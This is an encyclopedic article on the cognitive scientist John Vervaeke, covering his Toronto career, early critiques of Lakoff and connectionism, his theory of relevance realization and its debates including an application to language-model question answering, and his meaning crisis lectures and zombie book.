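# John Vervaeke, cognitive scientist and public philosopher of meaning

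## Education and teaching at the University of Toronto

John Vervaeke is a philosopher and cognitive scientist who has taught at the University of Toronto since 1994. Most people outside the university who know of him found him through *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, his 2019 YouTube lecture series, or through later interviews, such as one on The Tim Ferriss Show, a popular American podcast. Readers interested in artificial intelligence may also come across him, because his main theory, relevance realization, concerns how a mind picks out what matters in a situation, and because he has lectured on AI to general audiences since 2007. But contributors to LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write, have hardly discussed him so far, according to the forum's own entry, *John Vervaeke*.

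Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychology, philosophy, neuroscience, linguistics and computer science. In its description of the first-year course *COG100H1*, the University of Toronto calls it the "interdisciplinary study of how minds work in humans, animals, and machines". If a child says "goed" instead of "went", for example, a psychologist can record when the mistake appears and disappears. A linguist can write down the rule that the child has applied too broadly, a neuroscientist can look for the brain areas involved, and a programmer can build a system that learns verbs from examples and see whether it makes the same mistake. If it does, a philosopher may still ask whether the program explains anything about the child. Vervaeke co-wrote a paper on a very similar question in the 1990s.

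Much early work in the field treated thinking as the manipulation of symbols inside the head, somewhere between the senses and the muscles. In his own courses Vervaeke emphasizes a different picture, 4E cognition, according to his faculty profile, University of Toronto's *John Vervaeke*. The four Es are adjectives:

- *Embodied*: the build and condition of the body shape how a creature thinks.
- *Embedded*: surroundings carry part of the load, as when a cook lays out ingredients in the order of use and so has less to remember.
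- *Enacted*: a creature comes to know its world by acting in it. People judge the weight of a box by lifting it.
- *Extended*: thinking can reach past the brain into tools and other people, for instance into a notebook that someone with a failing memory relies on all day.

Some of these claims are stronger than others. Hardly anyone denies that bodies and surroundings influence thought, but there is disagreement over whether they are ever *part* of it. Critics of the extended claim say that a notebook helps a mind as glasses help an eye, without being part of it. Vervaeke has worked on the side of the stronger claims. In 2021 he and Dan Chiappe published two papers on the teams who explored Mars through rovers, one of which was about cognition distributed across a whole mission.

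### Degrees

Vervaeke earned an honours BA in philosophy, summa cum laude, from McMaster University in 1984 and an MA in philosophy from the University of Toronto in 1985, according to the *Curriculum Vitae of John Vervaeke*, which he wrote about 2022. He then returned to undergraduate study at Toronto and completed a BSc in 1991 as a specialist in cognitive science. He received his PhD in philosophy from Toronto in 1997, with Jack Stevenson as his supervisor.

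The title of the thesis was *The Naturalistic Imperative in Cognitive Science*. A naturalistic account of the mind treats thinking as part of nature and explains it by the kinds of causes that scientists accept elsewhere. This rules out an immaterial soul and, less obviously, any explanation that assumes the thing it should explain. For example, if someone says that people understand a sentence because an inner interpreter understands it for them, they still haven't explained understanding. The word "imperative" makes naturalism a demand on the whole field, not just one option within it.

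Vervaeke remained committed to naturalistic explanation after his thesis and applied it to some unlikely subjects. At a Toronto symposium in 2011, he offered a "completely naturalistic" theory of chi, the vital energy of Chinese martial arts. In 2020, he and the psychologist Gregg Henriques proposed a naturalistic framework for transcendent experiences in a two-part article. He often lectures on mysticism and awakening, which he likewise presents as things for psychology and neuroscience to explain.

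Some online profiles, including Podcast Mentions' *jordan peterson john vervaeke*, wrongly list Vervaeke's doctorate as psychology, perhaps because he has taught psychology students for decades.

### Posts at Toronto

Vervaeke began as a sessional lecturer in 1994, three years before he finished his doctorate. A sessional lecturer teaches a particular course for a fixed term and a set fee. The University of Toronto's *Job Posting* of June 2026, for the full-year introduction to cognitive science that Vervaeke used to teach, lists an appointment from 1 September to 30 April that pays between $19,994.95 and $22,457.80, depending on seniority. The course has an expected enrolment of 200 students and four teaching assistants, and applicants need at least a master's degree.

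Vervaeke's CV lists sessional teaching from 1994 to 2007, an overlapping contract lectureship from 2005 to 2007, more sessional teaching from 2008 to 2011, and then a three-year contract. From 2002 to 2008 he was also academic chair of the Dragon Academy, a school in Toronto. He became a permanent lecturer in July 2014, twenty years after his first class. He became an assistant professor, teaching stream, in 2016 and an associate professor, teaching stream, on 1 July 2020.

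Vervaeke is a professor in the teaching stream. This is a regular faculty post, but the job is mainly teaching, and the university judges him mainly on that. By contrast, a university or government pays the holder of a research chair mainly to do research, usually with fewer classes to teach. Teaching-stream professors may still do research, and Vervaeke publishes in refereed journals and directs a laboratory on consciousness and wisdom. But his title does not imply a large, well-funded research group, and it would be unfair to compare his list of papers with that of a colleague whose main duty is research.

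Vervaeke no longer directs the university's Cognitive Science program. According to his CV, he was its associate director from 2005 to 2007, acting director from July 2016 to July 2017, and director from July 2020. University College, which houses the program, announced in University of Toronto's *Class Notes* that the psychologist Dirk Bernhardt-Walther would become director for five years on 1 July 2024, so Vervaeke's term had ended by then. Bernhardt-Walther is on leave until July 2027, and the computer scientist Yang Xu is acting director, according to the program's staff list, University of Toronto's *People*. Some current web pages still list Vervaeke as director, including University College's profile of him. The biography at an Italian learning centre, Pari Center's *John Vervaeke*, correctly describes him as "former Director".

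Vervaeke remains on the faculty as an associate professor, teaching stream, in cognitive science, according to *University College* in the University of Toronto's calendar. The university's *Courses Offered by the Cognitive Science Program* lists him for one course in 2026–27, a fourth-year seminar in the fall term, and lists Mark Miller for the large introductory course.

### Courses and awards

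At the time of his CV, Vervaeke taught courses ranging from first-year introductory psychology to an advanced course on neuroscientific theories of consciousness. He also taught cognitive psychology, cognitive development, thinking and reasoning, and higher cognitive processes, the last of which covered intelligence, rationality and the psychology of wisdom. He placed special emphasis on insight problems, which people solve by suddenly seeing the situation differently rather than by working through steps. His seminars covered the nature of the self and the "mindfulness construct", meaning what psychologists actually measure when they say they measure mindfulness.

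Biographies of Vervaeke, such as the Pari Center's, often list "Buddhist psychology" among his subjects. This refers to his teaching in Buddhism, Psychology and Mental Health, which University of Toronto's *Final Assessment Report and Implementation Plan* (2023) identifies as a minor at New College, another of the university's colleges. There is no department or professorship of Buddhist psychology. Vervaeke taught the minor's course "Buddhism and Cognitive Science" for fifteen years. An older biography, UofT Mind Matters' *John Vervaeke*, also lists a course in the same program on the science of mindfulness meditation. He regularly taught undergraduates this combination of contemplative tradition and laboratory psychology long before 2019, and it later drew a large audience online.

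His biographies also tend to run awards and nominations together ("has won and been nominated for several"). He has won three teaching awards:

- the award of the Students' Administrative Council and the Association of Part-time Undergraduate Students, in 2001
- the Psychology Department's teaching award, in 2005
- the Ranjini Ghosh Excellence in Teaching Award, in 2012

Vervaeke was also nominated for the Prime Minister's Best Teacher Award and TV Ontario's Best Lecturer in Ontario, both in 2006, and for a Dean's Small Group Award in 2012, but his CV doesn't show that he won any of them. He won his three awards during the years when he had no permanent post. They are decent evidence that students and colleagues thought highly of his teaching.

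### The papers of the 1990s

Vervaeke's first publications were mostly critiques, usually of the linguist George Lakoff. Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson had argued that everyday metaphors reveal how people think. For example, English speakers talk of *attacking* a position, *defending* a claim and *winning* an argument because, in this view, they understand argument through war. Lakoff and Johnson held that abstract thought in general takes its structure from bodily experiences such as pushing, moving and keeping warm.

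Lakoff later applied related ideas to categories. In *Women, Fire, and Dangerous Things* (1987), he argued that many categories spread outward from a central case by chains of association. He was responding to the classical view that a category has a definition and anything that meets it is a full member. The title comes from Dyirbal, an Australian language in which one noun class includes women, fire and various dangerous things.

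Vervaeke continued this criticism for more than a decade. He and John Kennedy, a psychologist of perception, reviewed a book by Lakoff and Mark Turner in 1991 and returned to metaphor in papers in 1993, 1996 and 2004. He and the psychologist Christopher Green wrote "Women, Fire and Dangerous Theories" (1997), a critique of Lakoff's theory of categories that they and Kennedy had first presented at a conference in Montreal in 1993.

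The subtitle of the 1996 paper, "Falsifications and Multiple Meanings", points to two difficulties for any theory like Lakoff's. A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. Suppose the only evidence that people think of argument as war is that they use warlike words for it. The same words fit "argument is a sport" about as well, and "defend" may just have an ordinary second sense that speakers use without thinking of battle. It is then hard to see what would show that the theory was wrong. Supporters of conceptual metaphor have therefore looked for evidence outside language, in gesture and in laboratory tasks.

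Vervaeke teaches embodied cognition, though he started out by criticizing one of the best-known theories of embodied thought. The two are compatible, because one can hold that the body shapes thinking while denying that it does so through metaphor. In 2008 Kennedy and Vervaeke were still asking, in the title of another paper, how the body grounds the mind.

Green and Vervaeke raised a different worry about explanation in "What Kind of Explanation, if any, is a Connectionist Net?" (1996). A connectionist network, now usually called a neural network, consists of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Training adjusts the strengths over many examples until the network gives the right outputs. Today's language models are also neural networks. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained a network on the past tenses of English verbs, and partway through training it made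 errors much like a child's "goed". Admirers concluded that children might not need grammatical rules.

It is unclear what such a network explains. Its units are far too simple to describe real neurons, and they don't correspond in any obvious way to beliefs or rules. With enough adjustable connections, a network may match human behavior without being a theory of it. A connectionist can reply that the network at least shows what sort of mechanism could produce the behavior, and that it yields predictions, such as which abilities should fail first when some connections are damaged.

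In 1995, Green and Vervaeke gave two conference papers that connect the question to older disputes in philosophy. One concerned eliminativism, the view that a finished science of the mind will have no place for beliefs and desires. The other concerned mental causation, the problem of what a thought could cause if physical processes already cause everything we do.

In the year of his doctorate, Vervaeke and Chiappe also published a paper on rationality, "Fodor, Cherniak, and the Naturalization of Rationality", which discusses two philosophers, Jerry Fodor and Christopher Cherniak, who had both studied what a finite mind can manage. Even a rational person can't check all their beliefs for consistency with a truth table, the textbook method. The table has one row for every combination of true and false, so *n* independent beliefs need 2ⁿ rows. A hundred beliefs need about 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows, which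 would take some 40 trillion years to check at a billion rows a second, and people have far more than a hundred beliefs. A naturalistic account of rationality has to describe what people do instead, including how they come to consider a few of their beliefs and ignore the rest, which is the problem that Vervaeke's theory of relevance realization addresses.

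## The theory of relevance realization

Vervaeke often introduces the difficulty behind his theory with chess. A player has about 30 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are 30⁶⁰ paths through a game, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸. In a 2019 lecture, transcribed in Petersonsphere's *Ep. 27 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis Problem Formulation*, he says this is more than the estimated number of particles in the universe. Even if a brain had 10¹⁵ connections and each could examine a billion paths a second, the search would take about 4 × 10⁶⁴ seconds, while the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

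Relevance realization is Vervaeke's name for the process by which a living or thinking system homes in on what matters and ignores nearly everything else. He means "realize" in both its senses, to become aware of something and to make it actual. Chess players, for example, consider a few moves and never look at the rest. If they glanced at every bad move in order to reject it, they would be searching the whole space of moves, so they have to ignore bad moves without checking them.

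Chess programs can't search everything either. A standard technique, alpha-beta pruning, lets a program skip lines that cannot affect its choice of move, but even at best this leaves around 30³⁰ paths, or 2 × 10⁴⁴. So programs also use heuristics, rules of thumb such as "control the centre" that usually help but aren't guaranteed to. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, made heuristics central to their account of problem solving. Vervaeke admires that account but thinks it incomplete, because a heuristic only helps once somebody has set up the problem. Chess comes with a board, pieces and rules, but a task like "take good notes" has no such setup, and it is hard to say what good notes contain without using the word "relevant" or a synonym.

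The way a person sets up a problem can also make it easy or hopeless. In *Relevance, Meaning and the Cognitive Science of Wisdom*, Vervaeke and Ferraro (2013) discuss whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares of a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners missing. People who try out arrangements keep failing but can't prove that the task is impossible. But every domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners have the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so the dominoes can't cover them all. To see this, people need to notice that colour matters, rather than learn more facts or think faster.

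### The frame problem

In 1969, the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes met a narrow form of this difficulty when they tried to describe actions in logic. They found that they also had to state everything an action leaves unchanged. Moving a cup doesn't change the color of the walls, but a purely logical system needs a premise from which to derive that. This was the original frame problem, and logicians have since found workable solutions to it. Philosophers took over the name for the broader question of how a system can tell which facts and consequences bear on a task without checking them all.

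Daniel Dennett illustrated the broader problem in 1984 with a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, so when the robot pulls the wagon out, the bomb comes too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. It proves that pulling the wagon out won't change the colour of the walls, and the bomb goes off as it starts a proof about how often the wheels will turn. A third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it sits outside the room listing thousands of things to ignore.

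Vervaeke thinks the same problem underlies much of cognition, including how people sort things into categories. A spoon and a cathedral are both lighter than the Moon, and we could keep listing things they have in common. We don't group them together, because those similarities don't matter to us.

### Three arguments about representations and rules

An explanation of relevance is circular if it relies on something that already picks out what is relevant. Dennett's third robot has this problem, and so does the idea of an inner interpreter who understands sentences for a person. Vervaeke argues in *Meaning at Risk in the Age of Automated Information Processing* that explanations based on mental representations, logical inference or rules have it too.

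The argument about representations comes from the philosopher John Searle. An object has an indefinite number of properties, far more than anyone could take in. A person who represents the object grasps only some of them, which Searle calls an aspect. Which properties they pick out depends on what they are doing. A lecturer's marker is normally a thing to write with, but in a fight it might be a weapon. So a mind must already be separating relevant properties from irrelevant ones when it represents anything, and representations can't be the original source of that ability.

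Inference has a similar problem. A proposition has an enormous number of implications. A sailor may infer from "today will be windy" that the crossing will be rough, someone with a kite may infer that this is the afternoon to fly it, and someone staying indoors to watch films may infer nothing. Logic fixes the same implications in each case, so the implications alone can't determine which of them to draw. Vervaeke takes this point from Jerry Fodor, one of the best-known defenders of the idea that thinking is computation, who was criticizing his own side.

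Rules alone cannot do the selecting if, as the philosopher Harold Brown argued, no rule can state all its own conditions of use. For example, following the rule "Be kind" means acting differently with a small child than with a spouse, who may find it condescending to be treated like a child. A second rule could specify how to apply the first, but it would need a third rule to specify its own use, and so on without end. At some point a person has to be able to judge what the situation requires. Brown calls this ability a skill, and Vervaeke regards it as a case of relevance realization.

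These arguments are strong against a mind that reasons its way to relevance from sentences and explicit rules, but weaker against computation in general. A pocket calculator follows the rules of arithmetic without interpreting them, because its circuits work that way, so no regress starts. Vervaeke could answer that the calculator's designers decided in advance when each rule applies. But in a neural network, the kind of system he and Green examined in 1996, training determines much of this, and nobody writes the conditions down.

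Vervaeke also cites experiments by the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn, in which people followed several shapes as they moved around a screen. According to another lecture transcript, Petersonsphere's *Ep. 29 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, he says that people can point to where a red X has gone and still miss that it has become a blue square. He concludes that the mind can pick out a thing before it describes or categorizes it. That is reasonable, but it doesn't count against computation, since Pylyshyn was a prominent computationalist and made this ability part of a computational account of vision.

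### Trade-offs between opposed goals

*Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science* (Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards, 2012), which first appeared online in 2009, gives the main positive proposal for where relevance comes from, if not from representations or rules. Vervaeke wants a theory of how minds keep adjusting what they treat as relevant. He thinks relevant things have no property in common that makes them relevant, so the paper doesn't propose one. In Petersonsphere's *Ep. 31 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, he compares relevance with biological fitness. Thick fur helps in the Arctic and harms in the Sahara, so a list of fit traits would be useless, but Darwin could still explain how organisms come to fit their surroundings.

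The proposed mechanism is a set of trade-offs between opposed goals, with no supervisor to settle them. Each side pulls against the other, and the balance shifts with circumstances. The most general trade-off is between efficiency and resilience. For example, a hospital with no spare beds is efficient until there is an epidemic. Within it, the 2012 paper specifies three more:

| Trade-off | One side | The other side |
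|---|---|---|
| Cognitive scope | Compress experience into patterns that work in many situations | Keep the details of this particular situation |
| Cognitive tempering | Exploit what has paid off before | Explore alternatives |
| Cognitive prioritization | Focus effort on one goal | Spread effort over several |

Cognitive tempering involves two opposing tendencies. Learning from reward draws an animal back to places where it found food, while inhibition of return makes it less likely to go straight back to what it has just inspected. Suppose a bird values bush A at 10 and bush B at 6, and each visit temporarily subtracts 5 from the pull of the bush it has just visited. The bird feeds at A first, which reduces A's pull to 5, so it tries B next. It finds few berries there and lowers B's value to 3. It then returns to A and stays, because A's reduced pull of 5 is still greater than 3. Once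 the berries run down and A's value drops below 8, its pull falls below 3 and the bird goes to look at B again.

Two simple tendencies produce behaviour that looks like good judgment about where to search, though neither requires the bird to assess whether B is relevant. This is how the theory is meant to avoid circularity. However, the example assumes that berries matter to the bird, and it is so easy to program that it hardly supports the view that algorithms cannot capture relevance.

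When Vervaeke published the paper with Timothy Lillicrap and Blake Richards, Lillicrap was at Queen's University in Ontario and Richards was at Oxford. Both became well-known AI researchers. Lillicrap joined DeepMind and worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Richards became a professor at McGill University and a member of Mila, the Montreal AI institute, and studies how brains might learn in ways that resemble deep learning. Crediting the theory with any of this would be a stretch, though exploration and exploitation are standard terms in the reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo.

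### Intelligence, wisdom and four kinds of knowing

In 2013 Vervaeke and Leo Ferraro published two chapters that extended the theory. One concerns general intelligence, the ability psychologists infer because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Vervaeke and Ferraro connect it to relevance realization and look for the process in the timing of brain activity and the pattern of connections in the brain. In his lectures Vervaeke adds that working memory, which is closely related to intelligence scores, seems to act as a filter for relevance. This fits the theory, but psychologists still disagree about whether the link between test scores reflects a single underlying process.

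In the other chapter, on wisdom, Vervaeke and Ferraro distinguish foolishness from ignorance, which more facts can cure. In their example, someone with a good theory of marriage can give other couples useful advice, but to repair their own marriage they may have to see how they have been deceiving themselves, and then change. Vervaeke uses "wisdom" to mean the skill of reducing self-deception and strengthening one's connection to the world.

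Vervaeke thinks self-deception comes with intelligence, because both depend on ignoring things. For example, people judge the danger of flying by how easily they remember plane crashes. This is much quicker than calculating probabilities, but it leaves them nervous about a friend's flight and relaxed about the drive to the airport, which is more dangerous. People can't think without such shortcuts, so they have to keep correcting them.

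Vervaeke emphasizes practice because good advice may not be enough. In the nine-dot puzzle, people have to join three rows of three dots with four connected straight lines, and most fail because they treat the outline of the dots as a boundary. The psychologists Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba found that telling people to go outside this boundary helped very little.

This is also why he distinguishes four kinds of knowing. A teacher may know *that* a pupil is dyslexic, which is propositional knowing, and know *how* to explain fractions, which is procedural. Perspectival knowing is grasping what a situation is like from within, as when the teacher senses that the class is lost. Participatory knowing comes from having a role in a world. For example, a person is a teacher partly because of the classroom, which is itself a classroom partly because of what teachers and pupils do there.

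Vervaeke holds that each kind of knowing depends on the next. Applying a rule takes skill, a skill is useless without a sense of the situation, and what stands out in a situation depends on one's role in it. Some philosophers would reject the first step, including Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who argued in 2001 that knowing how to do something is a form of knowing that something is so. Participatory knowing is the most controversial of the four, because fitting into a role may make knowledge possible without being a kind of knowledge.

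### Predictive processing

In a 2022 paper, Brett Andersen, Mark Miller and Vervaeke linked the theory to predictive processing, the view that a brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from its errors. The brain gives each error a weight, called *precision*, based on how reliable it takes the signal to be. A driver in fog relies less on sight and more on memory of the road. According to the host of an interview in Petersonsphere's *Exploring the Mind*, the paper treats trade-offs in precision weighting as central to our ability to ignore things intelligently. A driver who gives too much weight to new signals is distracted by irrelevant changes, while too little weight can mean failing to notice a parked lorry.

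Researchers outside psychology have used the theory in a similar form. Carl, Mizowaki and colleagues (2025) use it in *From Representation to Enactment* to describe how certain phrases and possible translations stand out to a translator.

But reliability may not be the same thing as relevance. A ticking clock gives a very reliable signal, and we usually ignore it. Andersen and his co-authors can reply that a brain also favours actions that reduce its errors quickly, and a clock offers little to learn. Critics aren't satisfied. *Framing the predictive mind* is sympathetic to this line of work but disputes the claim that relevance is the same thing as precision weighting. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) argues that active inference, the version of predictive processing that also covers action, has not solved the problem of relevance, and that no other framework in cognitive science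 has either, which would include Vervaeke's.

### Can algorithms realize relevance?

*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger et al., 2024) presents the boldest version of the theory. It argues that all living things, even bacteria, realize relevance, and that algorithms cannot. Vervaeke co-wrote the paper with Jaeger, Riedl, Alex Djedovic and Denis Walsh.

Vervaeke and his co-authors distinguish between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as chess, someone has already fixed what exists and what can happen. Organisms live in a large world, where no one can list in advance everything that might turn out to matter. An algorithm, they argue, needs a defined space to search. Finding the right space is another search problem, which needs its own defined space, and so on without end. Since organisms do realize relevance, they conclude that organisms must do it by something other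 than computation.

Their alternative begins with metabolism. A cell makes and repairs its own parts, each of which depends on others that the cell also makes, and it dies if this stops. So some things are good or bad for the cell, and its goals are its own. What is relevant to an organism therefore depends on its body as well as its surroundings. To a paramecium, water is as thick as syrup and has to be drilled through, while a porpoise hardly notices the thickness. A program's goals, by contrast, come from outside. Jaeger had already argued in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) that artificial "agents" are not proper agents.

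Jaeger and colleagues also apply this argument to Vervaeke's earlier work. They write that the 2012 trade-offs and the formal versions of predictive processing are still computational, and that both assume goals without explaining them. The bird example shows why this criticism is fair. Their own account better explains where goals come from.

The argument against algorithms is less convincing. If choosing a frame always required another frame, the regress would stop organisms as well. Organisms escape it because evolution and development have given them ways of responding that they never had to choose. Jaeger and colleagues would say that a cell maintains those ways of responding itself, whereas a programmer supplies the machine's. That difference is real, but it concerns where a frame comes from and doesn't show that framing is beyond computation. Jaeger and colleagues also appeal to Gödel's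 proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. It doesn't follow that bacteria, or people, can do something that no algorithm can.

The authors accept that a program could simulate relevance realization, at least superficially. They deny that the simulation would be the real thing, because they regard computation as a description that people impose on physical processes. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) replies to arguments of this type in connection with consciousness. It grants that the symbols people assign to a machine depend on the observer, but defends the idea that a physical system also has computational structure of its own. In *Scaling Relevance Realization from Life to Mind*, Tobias Kroner builds on the 2012 and 2024 papers and draws implications for the development of "enactive AI".

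### A version for language models

In *Realize What Matters* (September 2026), Theologitis, Light and colleagues at the University of Washington used the theory to design software meant to let language models answer questions whose evidence is scattered across more documents than a model can read at once. They took three principles from the theory. A system should look for what matters to the task, revise its view of what matters as it learns more, and choose a structure that suits what it finds.

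Their program, R3CON, first has a model summarize what each document contributes to the question. The model then rereads each document along with the summaries of the others, but without its own earlier summary of that document, which might mislead it. Next, it designs a format for the evidence, such as a table or a hierarchy, and fills it in from the original documents. Finally, a coding agent, a model that writes and runs its own code, uses the result to work out the answer.

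The paper illustrates this with *Dracula*, a novel made up of letters, diaries and newspaper cuttings. The task is to count the people Dracula killed on his voyage to England and during his stay. A newspaper reports an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's helm, which means little until one reads in the ship's log that the captain planned to tie his hands to the wheel. R3CON found all 13 victims, while all nine rival systems failed.

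On CorpusQA, a benchmark whose questions each cover hundreds of documents, R3CON got 70.6% right, against 50.8% for the best of nine rivals. On another benchmark, Loong, it scored 37.4% against 29.0%. R3CON was 27 points ahead on CorpusQA's financial questions but practically level with the best rival on Loong's legal cases. It was about as accurate on CorpusQA as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the much larger Claude Sonnet 5 (71% against 70%), but it cost $439 against Claude Code's $1,625.

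Theologitis and colleagues also removed parts of the program to see what each contributed. Accuracy on CorpusQA fell to 52.6% without the summaries and to 63.2% without the structuring step. So both parts help, and the search for relevant material helps most. This is some evidence that the theory is a good source of design ideas, but weak evidence that it is true of minds, since an engineer who had never heard of Vervaeke might also design a program that reads everything twice. R3CON also lacks the opposed processes at the core of the 2012 proposal.

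R3CON's success may count against the 2024 claim. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that it works in a small world, where a user supplies the question and the documents, and nothing is at stake for the program if its answer is wrong. But they also hold that algorithms can't frame problems and need a programmer to provide the frame, at least indirectly. For the question about Dracula's victims, the model itself chose to separate deaths on the voyage from deaths in England, and to record each victim's name, the cause of death and the evidence. This was a modest piece of framing that no programmer had specified.

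They could reply that the model absorbed its frames from human writing. But people also get most of their frames from others, so the difference would have to lie in having something at stake. The 2024 claim would then be mostly about what a system is, and very little about what it can do. Vervaeke and Kennedy asked in 1996 what would show Lakoff's theory of metaphor to be false, and the same question applies here. Jaeger and colleagues come closest to a test when they claim that open-ended evolution requires a drive to go on living, and R3CON has no bearing on that claim.

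## The meaning crisis lectures, the books and the foundation

In 2017 Vervaeke applied his ideas about foolishness and wisdom to a whole culture in *Zombies in Western Culture*, a book of about a hundred pages. Vervaeke, Mastropietro and Miscevic (2017) argue that zombies became popular because they express a loss of meaning in the modern West. They count over 600 zombie films made since 1920, more than half of them in the preceding ten years. From 2001 people also dressed up as zombies and shuffled through cities together, and about 9,000 did so in Mexico City in 2011.

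Vervaeke and his co-authors find it significant that zombies differ from older monsters such as the vampire, which has a castle, plans and some charm. Zombies have no language or home, move in crowds without cooperating, and eat constantly without being nourished. They aren't evil, and their stories seldom end with a victory or a lesson, because there are always more zombies. Vervaeke and his co-authors also see a distortion of Christianity's promises that the dead will rise to new life and that the end of the world will reveal the truth, since zombies rise without anything improving or anyone learning anything.

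Other critics had read zombies as symbols of consumerism, death or environmental damage. Vervaeke and his co-authors find each reading plausible but too narrow, because the others fit as well. Their own reading has the same problem, since a monster that can stand for almost any human failing can also stand for a loss of meaning. They also treat the boom in superhero films as a sign that people miss religion, because heroes like Superman resemble Christ. If hopeless monsters and godlike heroes both count as evidence, it is hard to think of a successful film that would count against the theory, so the case for a crisis has to rest on evidence other than films.

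### The argument for a crisis

In the book, a worldview is both a model of the world and a model for acting in it. Cutting a few flowers and carrying them indoors can be a declaration of love, but only among people who share an understanding of what the flowers mean. The book's term for the loss of a worldview is *domicide*, the destruction of home.

Their main example is Grassy Narrows, an Anishinaabe community in northwestern Ontario that the Canadian government moved to a new reserve in 1963. The new houses were better, and schools, roads and electricity were closer. But the government put the houses close together. On the old reserve, clans had lived far apart in circular compounds, whose positions showed each clan's place in the community. By 1970 violence, suicide and unemployment had risen sharply. Mercury from upstream was also poisoning the river, and as many as 1,000 people showed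 symptoms. Vervaeke and his co-authors acknowledge the poisoning but answer that residents trace the trouble to the move, which came before the symptoms. Even so, the forced move and the poisoned river make it hard to tell how much harm the loss of a worldview did.

The authors think that the decline of Christianity has had a similar but slower effect on the modern West, even though its people were not relocated. They cite Pew Research Center surveys in which nearly a quarter of Americans, and a third of adults under 30, had no religious affiliation. Of the unaffiliated, 58% felt a deep connection with nature or the earth, the same share as among Americans overall. The authors take this as a sign that people still want a spiritual life, but it could equally mean that people can leave religion and stay as connected to the world as everyone else.

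The figures on suicide are the weakest part of the book. The authors write that the rate among Americans aged 35 to 64 had tripled by 2010, but the study they cite, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found a rise of 28% since 1999. They also report that suicide rose by 60% worldwide over 45 years and that there are about 25 attempts for every suicide, and conclude that attempts rose by 1,500%. But if the ratio stays the same, attempts also rise by 60%, for example from 2,500 to 4,000 as suicides rise from 100 to 160. The World Health Organization later estimated that the suicide rate rose by 17% in the Americas between 2000 and 2019 but fell by 47% in Europe. The fall in Europe doesn't fit well with a crisis of the whole West, although the authors do describe America as its epicentre.

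The book is better on self-deception. It draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between liars, who care what the truth is because they want to hide it, and bullshitters, who care only about the effect of what they say. Vervaeke and his co-authors point out that people can't simply lie to themselves. Someone who knows they have $1,000 in the bank can't decide to believe they have $100,000. But they can keep turning their attention to something attractive until it seems important, whether or not it is true. This account doesn't depend on the zombies, and it extends Vervaeke's theory of relevance to advertising and politics.

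Christopher Mastropietro has remained Vervaeke's main co-author on the meaning crisis. He took a BA in semiotics, philosophy and political science at Toronto and began working with Vervaeke in 2012, according to Open Book Publishers. Vervaeke's CV lists three more pieces they wrote together, from 2020 and 2021, one on the symptoms of the crisis and two on dialogue as a response to it. Filip Miscevic, a former student of Vervaeke's, had gone on to a doctorate in cognitive science at Indiana University by the time the book came out. The book is their only joint work on Vervaeke's CV.

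### What Vervaeke means by the meaning crisis

The meaning crisis is Vervaeke's thesis that the modern West has lost the practices, shared worldview and communities through which people cultivated wisdom. A medieval monk, for example, had a daily routine of prayer, a worldview in which prayer made sense, and a monastery of people who lived the same way. Someone who downloads a meditation app has a practice but may lack both a shared worldview and a community.

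Vervaeke is concerned with meaning *in* life, which people have when their lives make sense to them and connect them to something that matters. The meaning *of* life would be a purpose that God or the universe had set for everybody. A nurse may have no opinion about that and still find her work and family deeply meaningful. So even if most people in the West have stopped believing in a cosmic purpose, their lives may still feel meaningful. To show that there is a meaning crisis, Vervaeke needs evidence about how people live as well as a history of what they believed.

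### The lectures of 2019

Vervaeke gave the full argument in *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis*, fifty roughly hour-long lectures that he released on YouTube between January and December 2019. Andrew Conner, who has written about the series, tells Chapman in *Meaning lost or muddled by metaphysics* that the first half is largely history and the second largely cognitive science.

Vervaeke starts his history in the Bronze Age, when, he says, people found meaning all around them and didn't worry about it. In the Axial Age, roughly the middle of the first millennium BC, people in several parts of the world began to reflect on their own thinking. They came to see a gap between the everyday world and a truer or more divine one, and developed meditation, prayer and philosophical debate to bridge it.

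By the late Middle Ages, Christian thinkers had combined three kinds of order, which the zombie book also describes:

- *Nomological*: the universe makes sense, because the mind can take on the structure of the things it knows. This came from Aristotle.
- *Narrative*: history is a story that runs from creation through the fall to redemption, and each person has a part in it.
- *Normative*: some things are more real and more valuable than others, and people can climb towards the highest of them through reason and love.

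In Vervaeke's account, these orders then broke down. William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century theologian, put God's will before God's reason and held that the order people find in the world comes from language. Martin Luther taught that nobody could earn salvation, and Protestant countries closed the monasteries, where people had trained in wisdom. Aristotle had thought an observation reliable if the senses were healthy, the air was clear and other people agreed. Observations that the sun goes round the earth met those conditions, but Copernicus showed that they were wrong. Galileo found that objects keep moving without any purpose of their own. Descartes separated mind from matter. Fascist and communist movements later tried to fill the role of religion, with disastrous results.

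Most of this is standard intellectual history, as Chapman remarks. It is harder to show how theologians' ideas affected the lives of ordinary people, since few of them had read Aquinas and there are no medieval surveys about meaning in life. Parts of the story might still be testable. For example, Spain and Italy kept most of their monasteries for some three centuries after the Reformation, so if the closures did much harm, one would expect signs of it earlier in the Protestant north.

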